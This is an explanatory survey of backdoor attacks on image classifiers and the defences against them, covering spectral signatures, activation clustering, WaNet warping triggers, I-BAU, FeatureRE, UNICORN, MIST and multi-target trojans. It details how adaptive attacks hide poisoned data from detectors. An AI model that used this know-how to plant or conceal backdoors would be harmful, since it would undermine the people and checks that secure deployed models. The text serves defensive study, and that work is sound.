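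Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, start by training a network on the suspect data. For each class, they record every image's features, the list of numbers that a late layer produces for it. They find the direction *v* in which these features vary most, and score each image by how far it lies from the class average along that direction:

score = ((features − average features) · v)²

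The defence deletes the highest-scoring images in every class and retrains the network from scratch. It works when the trigger alone determines the label, because training amplifies the trigger's signal until the poisoned images can be distinguished from the clean ones. The same calculation on raw pixels did not detect the poisoned images.

Tran and colleagues proved that the score separates the two groups if the squared distance between their average features is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the share of poisoned images in the class and σ² is an upper limit on how much each group varies in any direction. The squared distance must therefore be at least 60σ² when 10 per cent of the images are poisoned, and at least 600σ² when 1 per cent are. A few poisoned images with a weak signal fall outside this guarantee, although the method may still catch them.

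*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) takes a similar approach. It observes that a network gives a poisoned image and a genuine member of the target class the same label for different reasons. The defender compresses the features from the last hidden layer and uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to split each class into two groups. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that k-means produces two groups whether or not the class contains poisoned images, so the defender still has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning. The survey also warns that images with subtle triggers may not separate well from clean ones.

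Tran and colleagues had tested only small marks (a pixel, an X or an L). In their main results, one round of deletion left at most seven of the 500 mislabelled images in a class. Blended triggers proved harder to remove. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) put 150 blended images into the CIFAR-10 training set and tested both methods, along with two later ones, Tang and colleagues' SCAn and SPECTRE, which uses more robust statistics. They also built a new version of the attack to defeat all four.

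| Defence | Ordinary blend: poisoned images removed | Ordinary blend: ASR after retraining | Adaptive blend: poisoned images removed | Adaptive blend: ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.0% | – | 76.5% |
| Spectral Signatures | 53.8% | 58.6% | 13.3% | 62.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 0.0% | 87.8% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 87.8% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| SPECTRE | 96.4% | 5.7% | 6.9% | 69.0% |

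Only SPECTRE stopped the ordinary attack, and the adaptive version defeated SPECTRE too.

### How the adaptive attack hides the cluster

An ordinary trojan teaches the network to choose a label from the trigger alone. Qi and colleagues made the trigger a less reliable guide to the label by leaving the correct labels on some of the training images that carried it. To fit these images too, the network has to combine the trigger with the picture's ordinary features, so poisoned images end up closer to clean ones. Tang and colleagues' cover images use a similar idea, but SPECTRE still found every poisoned image in their attack.

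The correctly labelled images also weaken the trojan. To compensate, the attacker puts faint, partial and varied versions of the pattern in the training images and saves the full pattern, which is strong enough to overcome the weakening, for use after training. The variety also keeps the poisoned images from forming a tight group. The attack needed both the correctly labelled images and the varied patterns. SPECTRE cut the ASR to 9.1 per cent when the correctly labelled images were left out, and removing the varied patterns left an ASR of only 52.1 per cent before any defence.

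The attack works less often than the ordinary version, and it becomes easier to detect as the number of poisoned images approaches 1,000. Qi and colleagues also found that someone who already knew which images were poisoned could still see a difference in the features, so a better detection method might find it. They did not test the attack against Neural Attention Distillation or Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which do not rely on clusters.

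### Looking for pixels that barely change

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) also cleans the training data, but looks for the trigger in the pixels. A fixed trigger puts the same values in the same place every time, so those pixels vary less across the poisoned images than they otherwise would. Blending in a trigger with weight α multiplies a pixel's variance by (1 − α)². A solid patch (α = 1) therefore leaves no variance, while a weight of 0.5 leaves 25 per cent and a weight of 0.1 leaves 81 per cent.

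Their starting point resembles the Neural Cleanse sum, with an extra term:

ℓ + λ · |m| + γ · |m · V|

As before, ℓ is the loss and |*m*| the size of the mask. *V* is the variance of each pixel across the suspected images, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the new term penalises a mask that covers highly variable pixels. Solving this directly would be slow and might produce meaningless noise, so the researchers approximate it in stages:

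1. Train a very small network on the suspect data. It can learn a simple trigger but is poor at recognising real objects, so the 20 images in each class that it labels most confidently are probably poisoned, if any are.
2. Find the pixel that most influences these 20 decisions. Flag the class if that pixel matters significantly more or less in the class's least confident images.
3. Build a candidate trigger from pixels that have both a strong influence and a low variance, taking the colours from the average of the 20 images.
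4. Paste the candidate onto images from other classes, and discard it if it seldom changes their labels to the flagged class.
5. Train a detector for each remaining trigger, and use it to find the poisoned images in the whole training set.
6. Train a clean network without them.

The defender needs no trusted images, an advantage over most alternatives. The stages also produce a picture of the trigger that a person can inspect.

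Aseervatham and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent of the training images in CIFAR-10 and in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged images that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images that the method flags). A perfect score is 100 per cent. In the table, "all targets" means the attacker relabelled images from every class as the next class.

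| Trigger weight | CIFAR-10, one target | Tiny ImageNet, one target | CIFAR-10, all targets | Tiny ImageNet, all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (solid) | 99.30% | 99.02% | 93.63% | 66.50% |
| 0.5 | 98.68% | 98.05% | 91.68% | 42.55% |
| 0.2 | 96.85% | 93.62% | 72.08% | 9.15% |
| 0.1 | 93.34% | 83.12% | 56.16% | 0.00% |

The one-target scores are high, but they are weaker evidence about whole-image triggers than the word "blended" suggests. Of the six triggers, four were 3 by 3 pixels, one was 10 by 14, and only one spanned the image. The blended scores are averages over all six, so they mostly reflect performance on faint patches. A pattern that covered every pixel at the same weight would shrink the variance everywhere by the same factor, and the rescaling of *V* would cancel the effect. The method would then have to rely on its other stages.

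A high F1 score also does not guarantee a low ASR. At a weight of 0.2, a recall of 96.85 per cent would leave about 158 of the 5,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images in the training set. Qi and colleagues reached an ASR of 89.0 per cent with only 150, though they used a different trigger. The amount of poison affects detection too. SCAn detected none of their 150 ordinary blended images but scored 96.19 per cent in this experiment at the same weight. How well the variance method detects so few poisoned images is unknown.

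The method's clearest limit is that it needs a fixed trigger. If the pattern moves or changes from one image to the next, the variance at any given pixel may hardly fall. The partial patterns in Qi and colleagues' adaptive attack should weaken the signal for this reason, but Aseervatham and colleagues tested only ordinary patches and blends. For triggers that switch between a few known positions, they propose first grouping the suspected images by variance, but leave testing this to future work. They argue that an insider who can only alter data will probably use a fixed trigger, since triggers that depend on the image usually require control of the training. This argument doesn't cover someone who publishes a ready-made model, because that person controls the training.

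## Warping triggers that bend the image

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) uses a trigger that shifts an image's pixels slightly without adding anything to it, as if the picture were printed on a rubber sheet and tugged in a few places. The attacker trains the network, delivers the finished model and later warps any image they want it to misclassify.

### How the warp works

The attacker lays a coarse grid over the image, four points by four in the main experiments, and gives each point a small random shift. Smooth interpolation between the points then gives every pixel a shift of its own, and a last step keeps the shifts from reaching past the edge of the picture. The full set of shifts is the warping field, *M*. The attacker applies the same field to every image:

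x′(p) = x(p + M(p))

Here *p* is a position in the image. The warped image x′ takes its colour at *p* from a nearby position in the original, p + M(p). If that position falls between pixels, the formula uses a weighted average of the surrounding pixels. At the strength Nguyen and Tran used, a typical shift is a fraction of a pixel. They trained eight CIFAR-10 networks, each with a different random field, and the average ASR was 99.40 per cent, so an attacker can pick almost any field.

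Relabelling warped images was enough to plant a working trojan, but Neural Cleanse could detect it. The networks had learned to react to small pixel artefacts left by the warping, and Neural Cleanse found a few scattered dots that had the same effect. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode" to the training. About 10 per cent of the training images got the true warp and the attacker's label. Another 20 per cent got the same warp with random shifts added, and kept their correct labels. To fit both groups, the network has to recognise one particular warp and ignore others. Tang and colleagues' cover images similarly taught a network to ignore a patch on the wrong kind of sign.

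On German traffic signs, the trained network labelled 98.97 per cent of clean images correctly and gave the attacker's label to 98.78 per cent of warped ones. It still correctly labelled 98.01 per cent of images with a randomly disturbed warp.

### What people and defences noticed

Nguyen and Tran tested how visible the warp is by mixing 25 traffic-sign images with 25 triggered versions and asking 40 people which were genuine. They explained the attack to the participants first, and repeated the test for four older kinds of trigger.

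| Trigger | Wrong answers on triggered images | Wrong answers on clean images | Wrong answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% |
| Blended | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Faint stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Warp | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% |

The warp was far harder to spot than the others, but "imperceptible", the word in the paper's title, is too strong. People caught 61.4 per cent of the warped images, while random guessing would have caught about half. They could recognise one by a round sign that was not quite round, and another by a slightly curved edge. Someone glancing through thousands of training images, with no warning that some were warped, would presumably catch fewer.

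The defences of the time did worse than the people:

- Neural Cleanse gave every WaNet network an anomaly index below its threshold of 2. On two of the four datasets, the trojaned network scored lower than a clean one.
- Fine-Pruning never reached a point where the trojan had stopped working and clean accuracy was still good.
- STRIP failed because overlaying other pictures destroys the warp, so a warped image behaves like a clean one.
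- Spectral Signatures could not separate 1,172 warped images from 5,000 clean ones.

Nguyen and Tran also displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The trojan worked on 96 per cent of the photographs. The warp therefore survives being photographed, but the attacker had already applied it to the digital file. Because it distorts the whole picture, including the background, reproducing it on a real road sign would be much harder than putting a sticker on the sign. The warp is mainly a threat where people can submit image files.

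### Why no fixed pattern can copy a warp

Suppose the field makes a pixel take its colour from half a pixel to the right. Its new brightness is then the average of its own and its right-hand neighbour's. If both have a brightness of 100, nothing changes. If the edge of a sign runs between them and the neighbour has a brightness of 200, the pixel rises to 150. In another photograph the neighbour may be black, and the pixel falls to 50. For small shifts, the general rule is

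x′(p) − x(p) ≈ M(p) · ∇x(p)

where ∇x(p) measures how steeply the brightness changes around *p*. The shift is the same in every image, but the slope is not, so the change differs from image to image.

Neural Cleanse describes a triggered image as (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ, with the same mask *m* and pattern Δ for every image *x*. A pixel at a given position with a brightness of 100 therefore always gets the same new value, whatever surrounds it. No choice of *m* and Δ can leave it at 100 in one photograph, raise it to 150 in another and lower it to 50 in a third.

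Warping alone doesn't defeat trigger inversion, which needs only some pattern that activates the trojan. The scattered dots were enough to activate it until the noise mode removed that shortcut. Neural Cleanse then reconstructed patterns about as large as those for a clean network, so the target class no longer stood out.

Input-aware triggers more directly violate the assumption that the trigger is a fixed pattern. In an earlier attack by the same two researchers, a second network generates a new trigger for each image, and training penalises that network for giving two images the same trigger.

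Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, measured how much these triggers hurt searches in pixel space. For each of four attacks, they trained 20 trojaned and 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks and ran several detectors on them. K-arm, a faster relative of Neural Cleanse, classified every network correctly when the trigger was a patch. Its accuracy fell to 73 per cent for warps, 55 per cent for input-aware triggers and 50 per cent for an Instagram colour filter, the same score as calling every network clean.

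### I-BAU: one disturbance for all images

*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) keeps the search in pixel space but drops several of Neural Cleanse's assumptions. The method, I-BAU, does not look for a small mask, and it does not search class by class. It solves one problem:

minimise over θ [ maximise over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C: (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) ]

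Here θ stands for the network's weights, *L* is the error on a clean image xᵢ with the correct label yᵢ, and δ is a disturbance no larger than *C*. The repair alternates between two steps:

1. With the weights fixed, find the single disturbance that does most harm when added to all the clean images at once.
2. Adjust the weights so that the network labels the disturbed images correctly, then return to step 1.

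The first step searches for a disturbance δ that makes the network give any wrong answer, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class. The same δ is applied to every image, so it has to work on many images, as a trigger does. Ordinary adversarial training instead computes a new disturbance for each image.

A simple version of this loop gave erratic results over 20 runs. The first step never finds the exact worst disturbance, and every change to the weights also changes which disturbance is worst. I-BAU estimates that second effect and includes it in the update. Writing *H* for the average error, the update follows

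∂H/∂θ + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first term is the ordinary one. The second accounts for how δ would move if the weights changed.

With 5,000 clean images, I-BAU cut the attack success rate (ASR) of a blended trigger on German traffic signs from 99.91 to 5.01 per cent, and clean accuracy rose slightly. For single-target attacks on that dataset, I-BAU took about 8 seconds on average to bring the ASR below 20 per cent, while Neural Cleanse took 31 minutes. In a harder test with only 100 clean CIFAR-10 images, I-BAU reduced a watermark trigger's ASR from 99.96 to 4.00 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 84.92 to 76.9 per cent.

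Zeng and colleagues state that their formulation assumes nothing about the trigger beyond a limit on its size, *C*. This limit is not very restrictive, since in their tests the repair worked when *C* was larger than the real trigger, and setting it too high did little harm. However, the formulation also assumes that the trigger is the same pattern added to every image. Their proof that the repair carries over to new images covers only triggers of this kind. It does not cover warps, so whether I-BAU can remove them has to be tested by experiment.

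### FeatureRE: searching inside the network

Wang and colleagues moved the search from the pixels to the network's internal features. Their method, FeatureRE, relies on the fact that a trojan has to work whatever the picture shows, so a small group of neurons should have nearly the same activity for all triggered images. These images lie close to a hyperplane, a flat slice of the feature space, while clean images are spread out. The researchers saw this pattern in networks trojaned with six attacks, including WaNet and the input-aware attack.

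FeatureRE cuts the network in two after its last convolutional layer. The first part turns an image into features *a*, and the second part, *B*, turns features into a label. For a suspected target class *y*, the search minimises

L(B((1 − m) · a + m · t), y)

This is the Neural Cleanse formula with neurons in place of pixels. The mask *m* selects neurons and *t* gives the values they should take. Unlike pixel brightness, feature values have no natural limits, so an unrestricted search could find a combination that no image would produce. FeatureRE prevents this by training a small image-editing network, *F*, during the search and taking *t* from the features of the images *F* produces. The edited images must stay close to the originals, the selected neurons must respond to all of them in nearly the same way, and the mask may cover only about 5 per cent of the features. If the resulting mask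 and values make the model classify more than 80 per cent of images as *y*, FeatureRE reports a trojan.

The repair needs no retraining. It reverses the sign of each selected neuron's activity, so a value of 3 becomes −3 and the features no longer match the trojan's pattern.

Wang and colleagues compared this repair with I-BAU and with Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which trains the suspect network to imitate a fine-tuned copy of itself. Each table cell shows the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

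| Dataset and trigger | No defence | NAD | I-BAU | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, warp | 94.52% (99.22%) | 48.21% (65.87%) | 0.22% (94.87%) | 0.63% (99.20%) |
| German signs, warp | 99.70% (99.02%) | 62.76% (70.35%) | 0.86% (91.74%) | 0.00% (98.42%) |
| CIFAR-10, colour filter | 98.98% (91.30%) | 28.23% (81.66%) | 18.22% (87.45%) | 0.29% (91.26%) |
| CIFAR-10, warp | 98.17% (91.84%) | 27.52% (83.60%) | 6.84% (87.52%) | 0.04% (91.79%) |
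| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 92.44% (91.62%) | 34.00% (84.03%) | 10.33% (86.88%) | 0.38% (91.43%) |

On average, FeatureRE reduced the ASR from 96.76 to 0.26 per cent, while I-BAU left it at 7.29 per cent and NAD at 40.14 per cent. Clean accuracy averaged 94.6 per cent before the repairs, and fell to 94.4 per cent after FeatureRE, 89.7 per cent after I-BAU and 77.1 per cent after NAD. Those averages correspond to a fidelity of about 0.99 for FeatureRE, 0.88 for I-BAU and 0.48 for NAD.

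All three methods had ten clean images per class, which is 100 images for the digits and CIFAR-10 and 430 for the signs. That is realistic, but much less than the other two methods had in their own main tests. NAD had already done badly in its original tests when cut to 500 images, so its poor results here are probably due as much to the shortage of data as to the unusual triggers. The comparison shows that FeatureRE needs little data, but it does not show that the other two would fail against warps if they had more.

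I-BAU's results are more surprising. It searches for an added pattern, which cannot reproduce a warp, yet it left the ASR below 7 per cent on all three warped datasets and slightly beat FeatureRE on the digits. This is probably because the pattern only has to disrupt the same internal features as the warp does for training against it to weaken the trojan. The repair also lowered clean accuracy by about 4 to 7 percentage points. The argument that a warp cannot be written as a fixed pattern therefore explains why Neural Cleanse fails to find the trojan, but it is less useful for predicting which repairs will remove it.

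None of these figures includes recovery accuracy, so they do not show whether a repaired network would read a warped stop sign as "stop".

### What FeatureRE still assumes

The repair can work only if the search first finds the trojan. FeatureRE missed two of ten trojaned traffic-sign networks in the detection tests, and a defender who finds no trojan does not know which neurons to reverse.

FeatureRE also assumes that the trojan's features are separate from the ordinary ones. An attacker who controls the training can undermine this assumption. When Wang and colleagues added a training term that pushed the two kinds of feature together, FeatureRE's detection accuracy fell from 98 to 65 per cent. The attack still worked 93.67 per cent of the time, but the network's accuracy on clean inputs was 87.36 per cent, compared with 94.34 per cent under an ordinary patch attack. The researchers take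 the lost accuracy as a sign that a good trojan needs separate features. But a customer who has never seen a clean version of the model would not know that accuracy had dropped.

A later, wider test suggests that FeatureRE is less general than it first appeared. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, ran it on ten trojaned networks for each of eight attacks on four datasets. It did very well on the triggers it was built for, and found all ten WaNet networks on both CIFAR-10 and the German signs. For the much older blended trigger, it found six of ten on CIFAR-10 and four of ten on the signs, so broadening the search to include warps had not made it reliable on simpler triggers.

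The two groups got opposite results on one attack, which overlays faint stripes on the image. Wang and colleagues detected all ten such networks on CIFAR-10, while Pasini and colleagues detected none. Pasini and colleagues used a benchmark toolkit's default attack settings and had to adapt some of the published detection code, so the settings may be at fault rather than the method, although a defender cannot choose the attacker's settings.

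### UNICORN: learning where the trigger is simple

The same research group went a step further in *UNICORN* (2023). Pixel space suits patches and feature space suits warps, so UNICORN lets the search learn which space to use. It describes a triggered image as

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m) · φ(x) + m · Δ)

The function φ converts the image into another form, the mask and pattern change it there, and φ⁻¹ converts it back. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the method is the same as Neural Cleanse. Converting the image can help with a trigger such as faint stripes, which alter every pixel. If φ describes the image by its frequencies, the stripes become a large change to just a few numbers. UNICORN learns φ, the mask and the pattern together, using neural networks for φ and φ⁻¹.

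A sufficiently flexible φ could turn almost any image into almost any other, which would lead UNICORN to falsely detect a trigger in a clean network. To prevent this, UNICORN constrains how far the image may change and how the network's internal activity may respond. It no longer assumes a particular space, but it still assumes that some learnable, reversible translation makes the trigger simple, and that the trojan's activity is distinct from normal activity. The adaptive attack on FeatureRE targeted an assumption similar to the second one.

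### Detectors that do not look for a trigger

Two detectors from 2026 avoid the question of what the trigger looks like. Neither repairs the network.

MIST, the method that Pasini and colleagues proposed, checks updates to a model that the defender already trusts. The defender splits the original clean training data in half, trains a network on one half and fine-tunes it on the other, and repeats this 15 times with different splits. Each time, MIST records how the distribution of activity in the last convolutional layer changes for each class. This shows what a harmless update looks like. For a new update, it calculates

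D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where *x* lists the changes in the new update, μ is their average over the harmless updates and Σ describes how they normally vary together. A large D² means that the network has changed in an unusual way. MIST sets its threshold so that, if the changes follow a normal distribution, only about one harmless update in a thousand would exceed it.

MIST caught all ten WaNet networks on each of CIFAR-10, the German signs and a set of house numbers, with no false alarms. It did the same for input-aware triggers. On the German signs, Neural Cleanse caught only four of the ten WaNet networks and wrongly flagged seven of ten clean ones. On a dataset of faces, MIST caught only five of the ten WaNet networks, while FeatureRE caught all ten but wrongly flagged four clean networks. FeatureRE's accuracy there was 80 per cent and MIST's was 75 per cent.

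MIST needs a clean earlier version of the model and its training data. A company that updates its own classifier has both, and can go back to the earlier version if MIST rejects the update, but someone who downloads a finished model has neither. The earlier version also goes out of date as a reference. After one more harmless round of fine-tuning, MIST's average accuracy over all attacks and datasets fell from 95 to 89 per cent, mostly because it raised more false alarms.

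In *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis (2026) train one neural network to read the weights of another, so their method needs no images. The first network treats the suspect network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as the lines between them, then merges the neurons of each layer to compare whole layers. For each of three attacks (patch, blended and WaNet), the researchers trained 200 trojaned CIFAR-10 networks, each with a clean counterpart that had the same design, random seed and training settings.

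They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. On WaNet, the best version scored 1.000, while a version that never merged the neurons scored 0.553. But a much simpler detector that used only summary statistics of each layer's weights scored 0.997. The trojans in this collection had evidently left strong traces, which is less surprising given that the attacker had poisoned 5 to 50 per cent of the training data. The poisoning, as Kalogeropoulos and colleagues describe it, also used only relabelled images, without the random warps that Nguyen and Tran added to hide the trojan.

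These detectors make no assumption about the trigger's shape, but they learn from examples of the attack they are meant to catch. The researchers tested each detector on networks with the same architecture and dataset as its training networks, and only on kinds of attack included in its training. To check one downloaded network, a defender would first need hundreds of similar trojaned networks made with the attack they want to detect.

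## Several triggers or several targets in one model

An attacker using ordinary patch triggers can also defeat a defence by varying the number of triggers or target classes. Several triggers may all lead to one target class, or each may have its own. In an all-to-all attack, a single trigger leads to different targets, depending on the image's true class.

The table shows these arrangements for a handwritten-digit classifier. Each row gives the label the model assigns to a digit carrying that trigger.

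| Attack | Trigger | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many triggers, one target | Square | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| | Cross | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| All-to-all | Square | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Many triggers, many targets | Square | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Cross | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

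The usual all-to-all rule adds one to the class number and sends the last class back to the first. Training a model to follow it requires no special method. The BadNets experiments on handwritten digits included such an attack, which failed on only 0.56 per cent of triggered images.

*UMD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) treats an attack with many triggers and many targets as several ordinary attacks combined. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) takes the same view and says that some existing defences can therefore handle it. An all-to-all attack cannot be split up this way because all its targets share one trigger.

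### Why no class stands out

For each class, Neural Cleanse finds the smallest mask that makes the network assign images to that class, then looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. Suppose a ten-class network has one infected class, with a mask size of 16, and the other nine masks measure 88, 92, 95, 98, 102, 105, 108, 112 and 120. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 8. The infected class is 84 below the median, so its anomaly index is 84 ÷ (1.4826 × 8), or about 7.1, far above the threshold of 2. The next smallest mask scores 1.0.

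Suppose the attacker gives each of the ten classes its own small trigger, and the masks measure 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20. The median is 16 and the median distance from it is 2. Even the smallest mask scores only 4 ÷ (1.4826 × 2), or about 1.3, so the test flags nothing. Because the test compares the classes only with one another, it doesn't detect that a tiny patch can produce any label.

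The test can fail even when most classes are uninfected. In the original experiments, Neural Cleanse could find up to three infected classes out of ten for handwritten digits. With 43 classes of German traffic signs, it became unreliable once more than eight were infected.

Neural Cleanse misses an all-to-all trojan for a different reason. To test the digit 4, it searches for a small patch that turns every other digit into a 4, but the attacker's square turns only 3s into 4s. The search therefore finds only a much larger change, as it would in a clean network, and the same happens for every other class.

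If each target has its own trigger, a defender can skip the outlier test and repair every class. Neural Cleanse tested this on a network with a separate trigger for each of 43 German traffic signs. The searches still reconstructed the triggers, and training the network to ignore all of them cut the average attack success rate (ASR) to 2.83 per cent. The same repair should not work against an all-to-all trojan, because the class-by-class search does not find its trigger.

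### One trigger with several targets

Wang and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from using more targets. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a 3 by 3 white square on 5 per cent of the images, and varied the number of targets from one to ten. They ran six defences, including Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning. With one target, all six cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.4 per cent to below 12.1 per cent. None remained reliable with more targets, and the ASR stayed above 70 per cent in half of the tests. A defence called the Victim and the Beneficiary left an ASR of 0.7 per cent with one target, 4.6 per cent with two, 58.9 per cent with five and 85.4 per cent with ten.

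Another of the six, Anti-Backdoor Learning, assumes that a network learns the trojan faster than its legitimate task. This is plausible when a white square always leads to the same label. In an all-to-all attack, the network must recognise both the square and the object in the image, so the trojan is no longer the easier task.

That difficulty also costs the attacker something. When Wang and colleagues poisoned only 0.2 per cent of the training images, the ASR was 87.8 per cent with one target, 50.7 per cent with five and 43.8 per cent with ten. They recovered part of the loss by choosing the targets more carefully:

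1. Train a substitute network and average its features for each class.
2. Group classes with similar averages, such as cats and dogs.
3. Give each group a target whose features are far from its own, such as trucks.

The method raised the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 28 per cent. The average gain was 6.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 16.4 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The attacker only has to supply poisoned data, so someone with no control over the training could use the method.

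Xiang and colleagues designed their detector, UMD, for a single trigger with any number of targets. It examines pairs of classes, such as "3 becomes 4", in four steps:

1. For every pair, search for a small change that turns images of the source class into the target class. Ten classes give 90 pairs.
2. Test whether the change found for one pair also works for the others. If a patch that turns 3s into 4s also turns 7s into 8s, the two pairs probably belong to the same trojan.
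3. Select a group of pairs whose changes work well for one another and poorly for pairs outside the group.
4. Check whether the changes found for this group are unusually small compared with those for the remaining pairs.

In a ten-class model, an all-to-all trojan infects every class but only ten of the 90 pairs of source and target classes. Because the infected pairs are a minority, an outlier test can work on pairs even though it fails on classes.

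The second step, the transfer test, is essential because some pairs of classes are easy to confuse even in a clean network, so a small change to an input can move it from one class to the other. When Xiang and colleagues left out the test and looked only for pairs with small changes, the detector flagged all ten clean networks as trojaned. The pairwise version of Neural Cleanse had worked on one trojan in a digit classifier, but this result suggests it would raise many false alarms elsewhere.

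The full UMD detected 95 per cent of all-to-all trojans on CIFAR-10 and all of them on German traffic signs, while Neural Cleanse detected 30 and 35 per cent respectively. UMD correctly cleared 90 per cent of the clean networks on both datasets. It needed only 10 to 20 clean images per class, but it had to search 1,806 class pairs on the German signs. Xiang and colleagues also report that a defender can use the detected pairs to repair the network.

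Another defence is a detector trained on examples of trojaned models. In *Trojan Horse Training for Breaking Defenses against Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning*, Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran (2022) trained digit classifiers with all-to-all trojans to evade one such detector, which cut its success from 96.3 per cent to zero. The detector had caught the same kind of trojan before the attacker adapted, so the number of targets did not cause the fall.

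Some repairs do not need to identify a target. *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) presents a method that limits activity inside the network and makes no assumption about the number of source or target classes. The method was generally effective against all-to-all attacks with a chessboard pattern, a BadNets patch and a blended trigger, each tested on five networks. A trojan with several targets can therefore be removed, at least when it has only one trigger.

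### A separate trigger for each target

Rajabi and colleagues call their all-to-all attack "multi-target". *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks* (Harikumar, Rana and colleagues, 2022) uses the same term for an attack with a different trigger for each target. In its main CIFAR-10 test, seven of the ten classes were targets, and each had its own square of randomly coloured pixels. The attacker could place a square anywhere in the image, which makes the attack practical with real stickers. All the triggers worked every time, and the network's accuracy on clean images was 94.39 per cent, compared with 94.55 per cent for a clean network.

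Existing repairs did badly. Fine-Pruning had no useful effect until it had deleted all the neurons it could. Neural Attention Distillation lowered the ASR to 55.09 per cent and clean accuracy to 90.01 per cent, but the repaired network gave only 47.7 per cent of triggered images their correct labels. (The ASR and this recovery accuracy add up to more than 100 per cent, probably because some test images already belonged to the target class.)

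Harikumar and colleagues' defence, MTD, takes each image and each possible wrong label and searches for a change, covering at most a quarter of the image, that makes the model assign that label. It then pastes the change onto other clean images and records the labels the model gives them. A trojan's trigger should send nearly all of them to one class, while a change that depends on a quirk of the original image should have little consistent effect.

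MTD measures this with entropy, as STRIP does, but calculates it from the share of images assigned to each class. The entropy is low when most images get the same label. If a trigger works on at least a share 1 − δ of images, and there are *C* classes, its entropy cannot exceed

−(1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ) − δ log₂(δ ÷ (C − 1))

Harikumar and colleagues set δ to 0.1. With ten classes, this gives an entropy limit of about 0.79 bits, whereas an even spread of labels would give 3.32. MTD flags a class if any change found for it produces an entropy below the limit. Because the limit is fixed in advance, MTD can flag every class in a model.

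MTD correctly classified every network in the main test, while Neural Cleanse missed the trojans and flagged the clean networks. But the test included only 12 networks, one clean and two trojaned for each of four datasets. MTD was also less accurate at identifying the infected classes when many classes looked alike, with an F1 score of only 0.43 to 0.46 on a large face dataset.

MTD's need to confine its search to part of the image is a more serious limitation. Without this restriction, its F1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.0 to zero. When Harikumar and colleagues tested MTD on an ordinary fixed patch, they assumed that the defender knew where the trigger was. They suggest that a defender who does not know could search nine overlapping regions in turn, but they give no results for this. The assumption matters less for their own attack, because a trigger that works anywhere should also work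 in whichever region the defender searches. A blended or warping trigger covers the whole image, so it would not fit in any of these regions.

MTD is also only a detector. A defender could in principle use the possible triggers it reconstructs for unlearning, but Harikumar and colleagues did not test a repair.

### Ten triggers in one model

In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Li, He and colleagues planted ten different triggers in one network. The triggers included a single pixel, a checkerboard patch, a blended pattern, faint stripes, a colour filter, a warp and an input-aware trigger. Each appeared on a separate 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, as if ten attackers had poisoned the data independently.

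The researchers tried three ways of choosing the targets. In the first, all triggers shared one target. In the second, each trigger sent every class to the next one, which combines many triggers with an all-to-all attack. In the third, the targets were random. Each trigger presumably kept a single target, since a network could not learn to predict labels chosen at random again for every image.

The triggers hardly interfered with one another. Across four network designs, the average ASR was 98.50 per cent with one target, 88.04 per cent with all-to-all targets and 86.40 per cent with random targets. In one of these designs, ten triggers with a shared target worked as well on average as each trigger alone, and clean accuracy was only 0.23 percentage points lower. With only ten poisoned images per trigger, the average ASR fell to 33.25 per cent for one target and 2.97 per cent for all-to-all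 targets, although the input-aware trigger still reached 90.28 per cent with one target.

The results were different when Li and colleagues added the triggers one after another. This could happen in practice if someone downloaded a trojaned model and trained it further on data that another attacker had poisoned. The single-pixel trigger's attack success rate started at 91.85 per cent, then fell to 40.95 per cent after they added the checkerboard patch and to 2.48 per cent after they added a third trigger.

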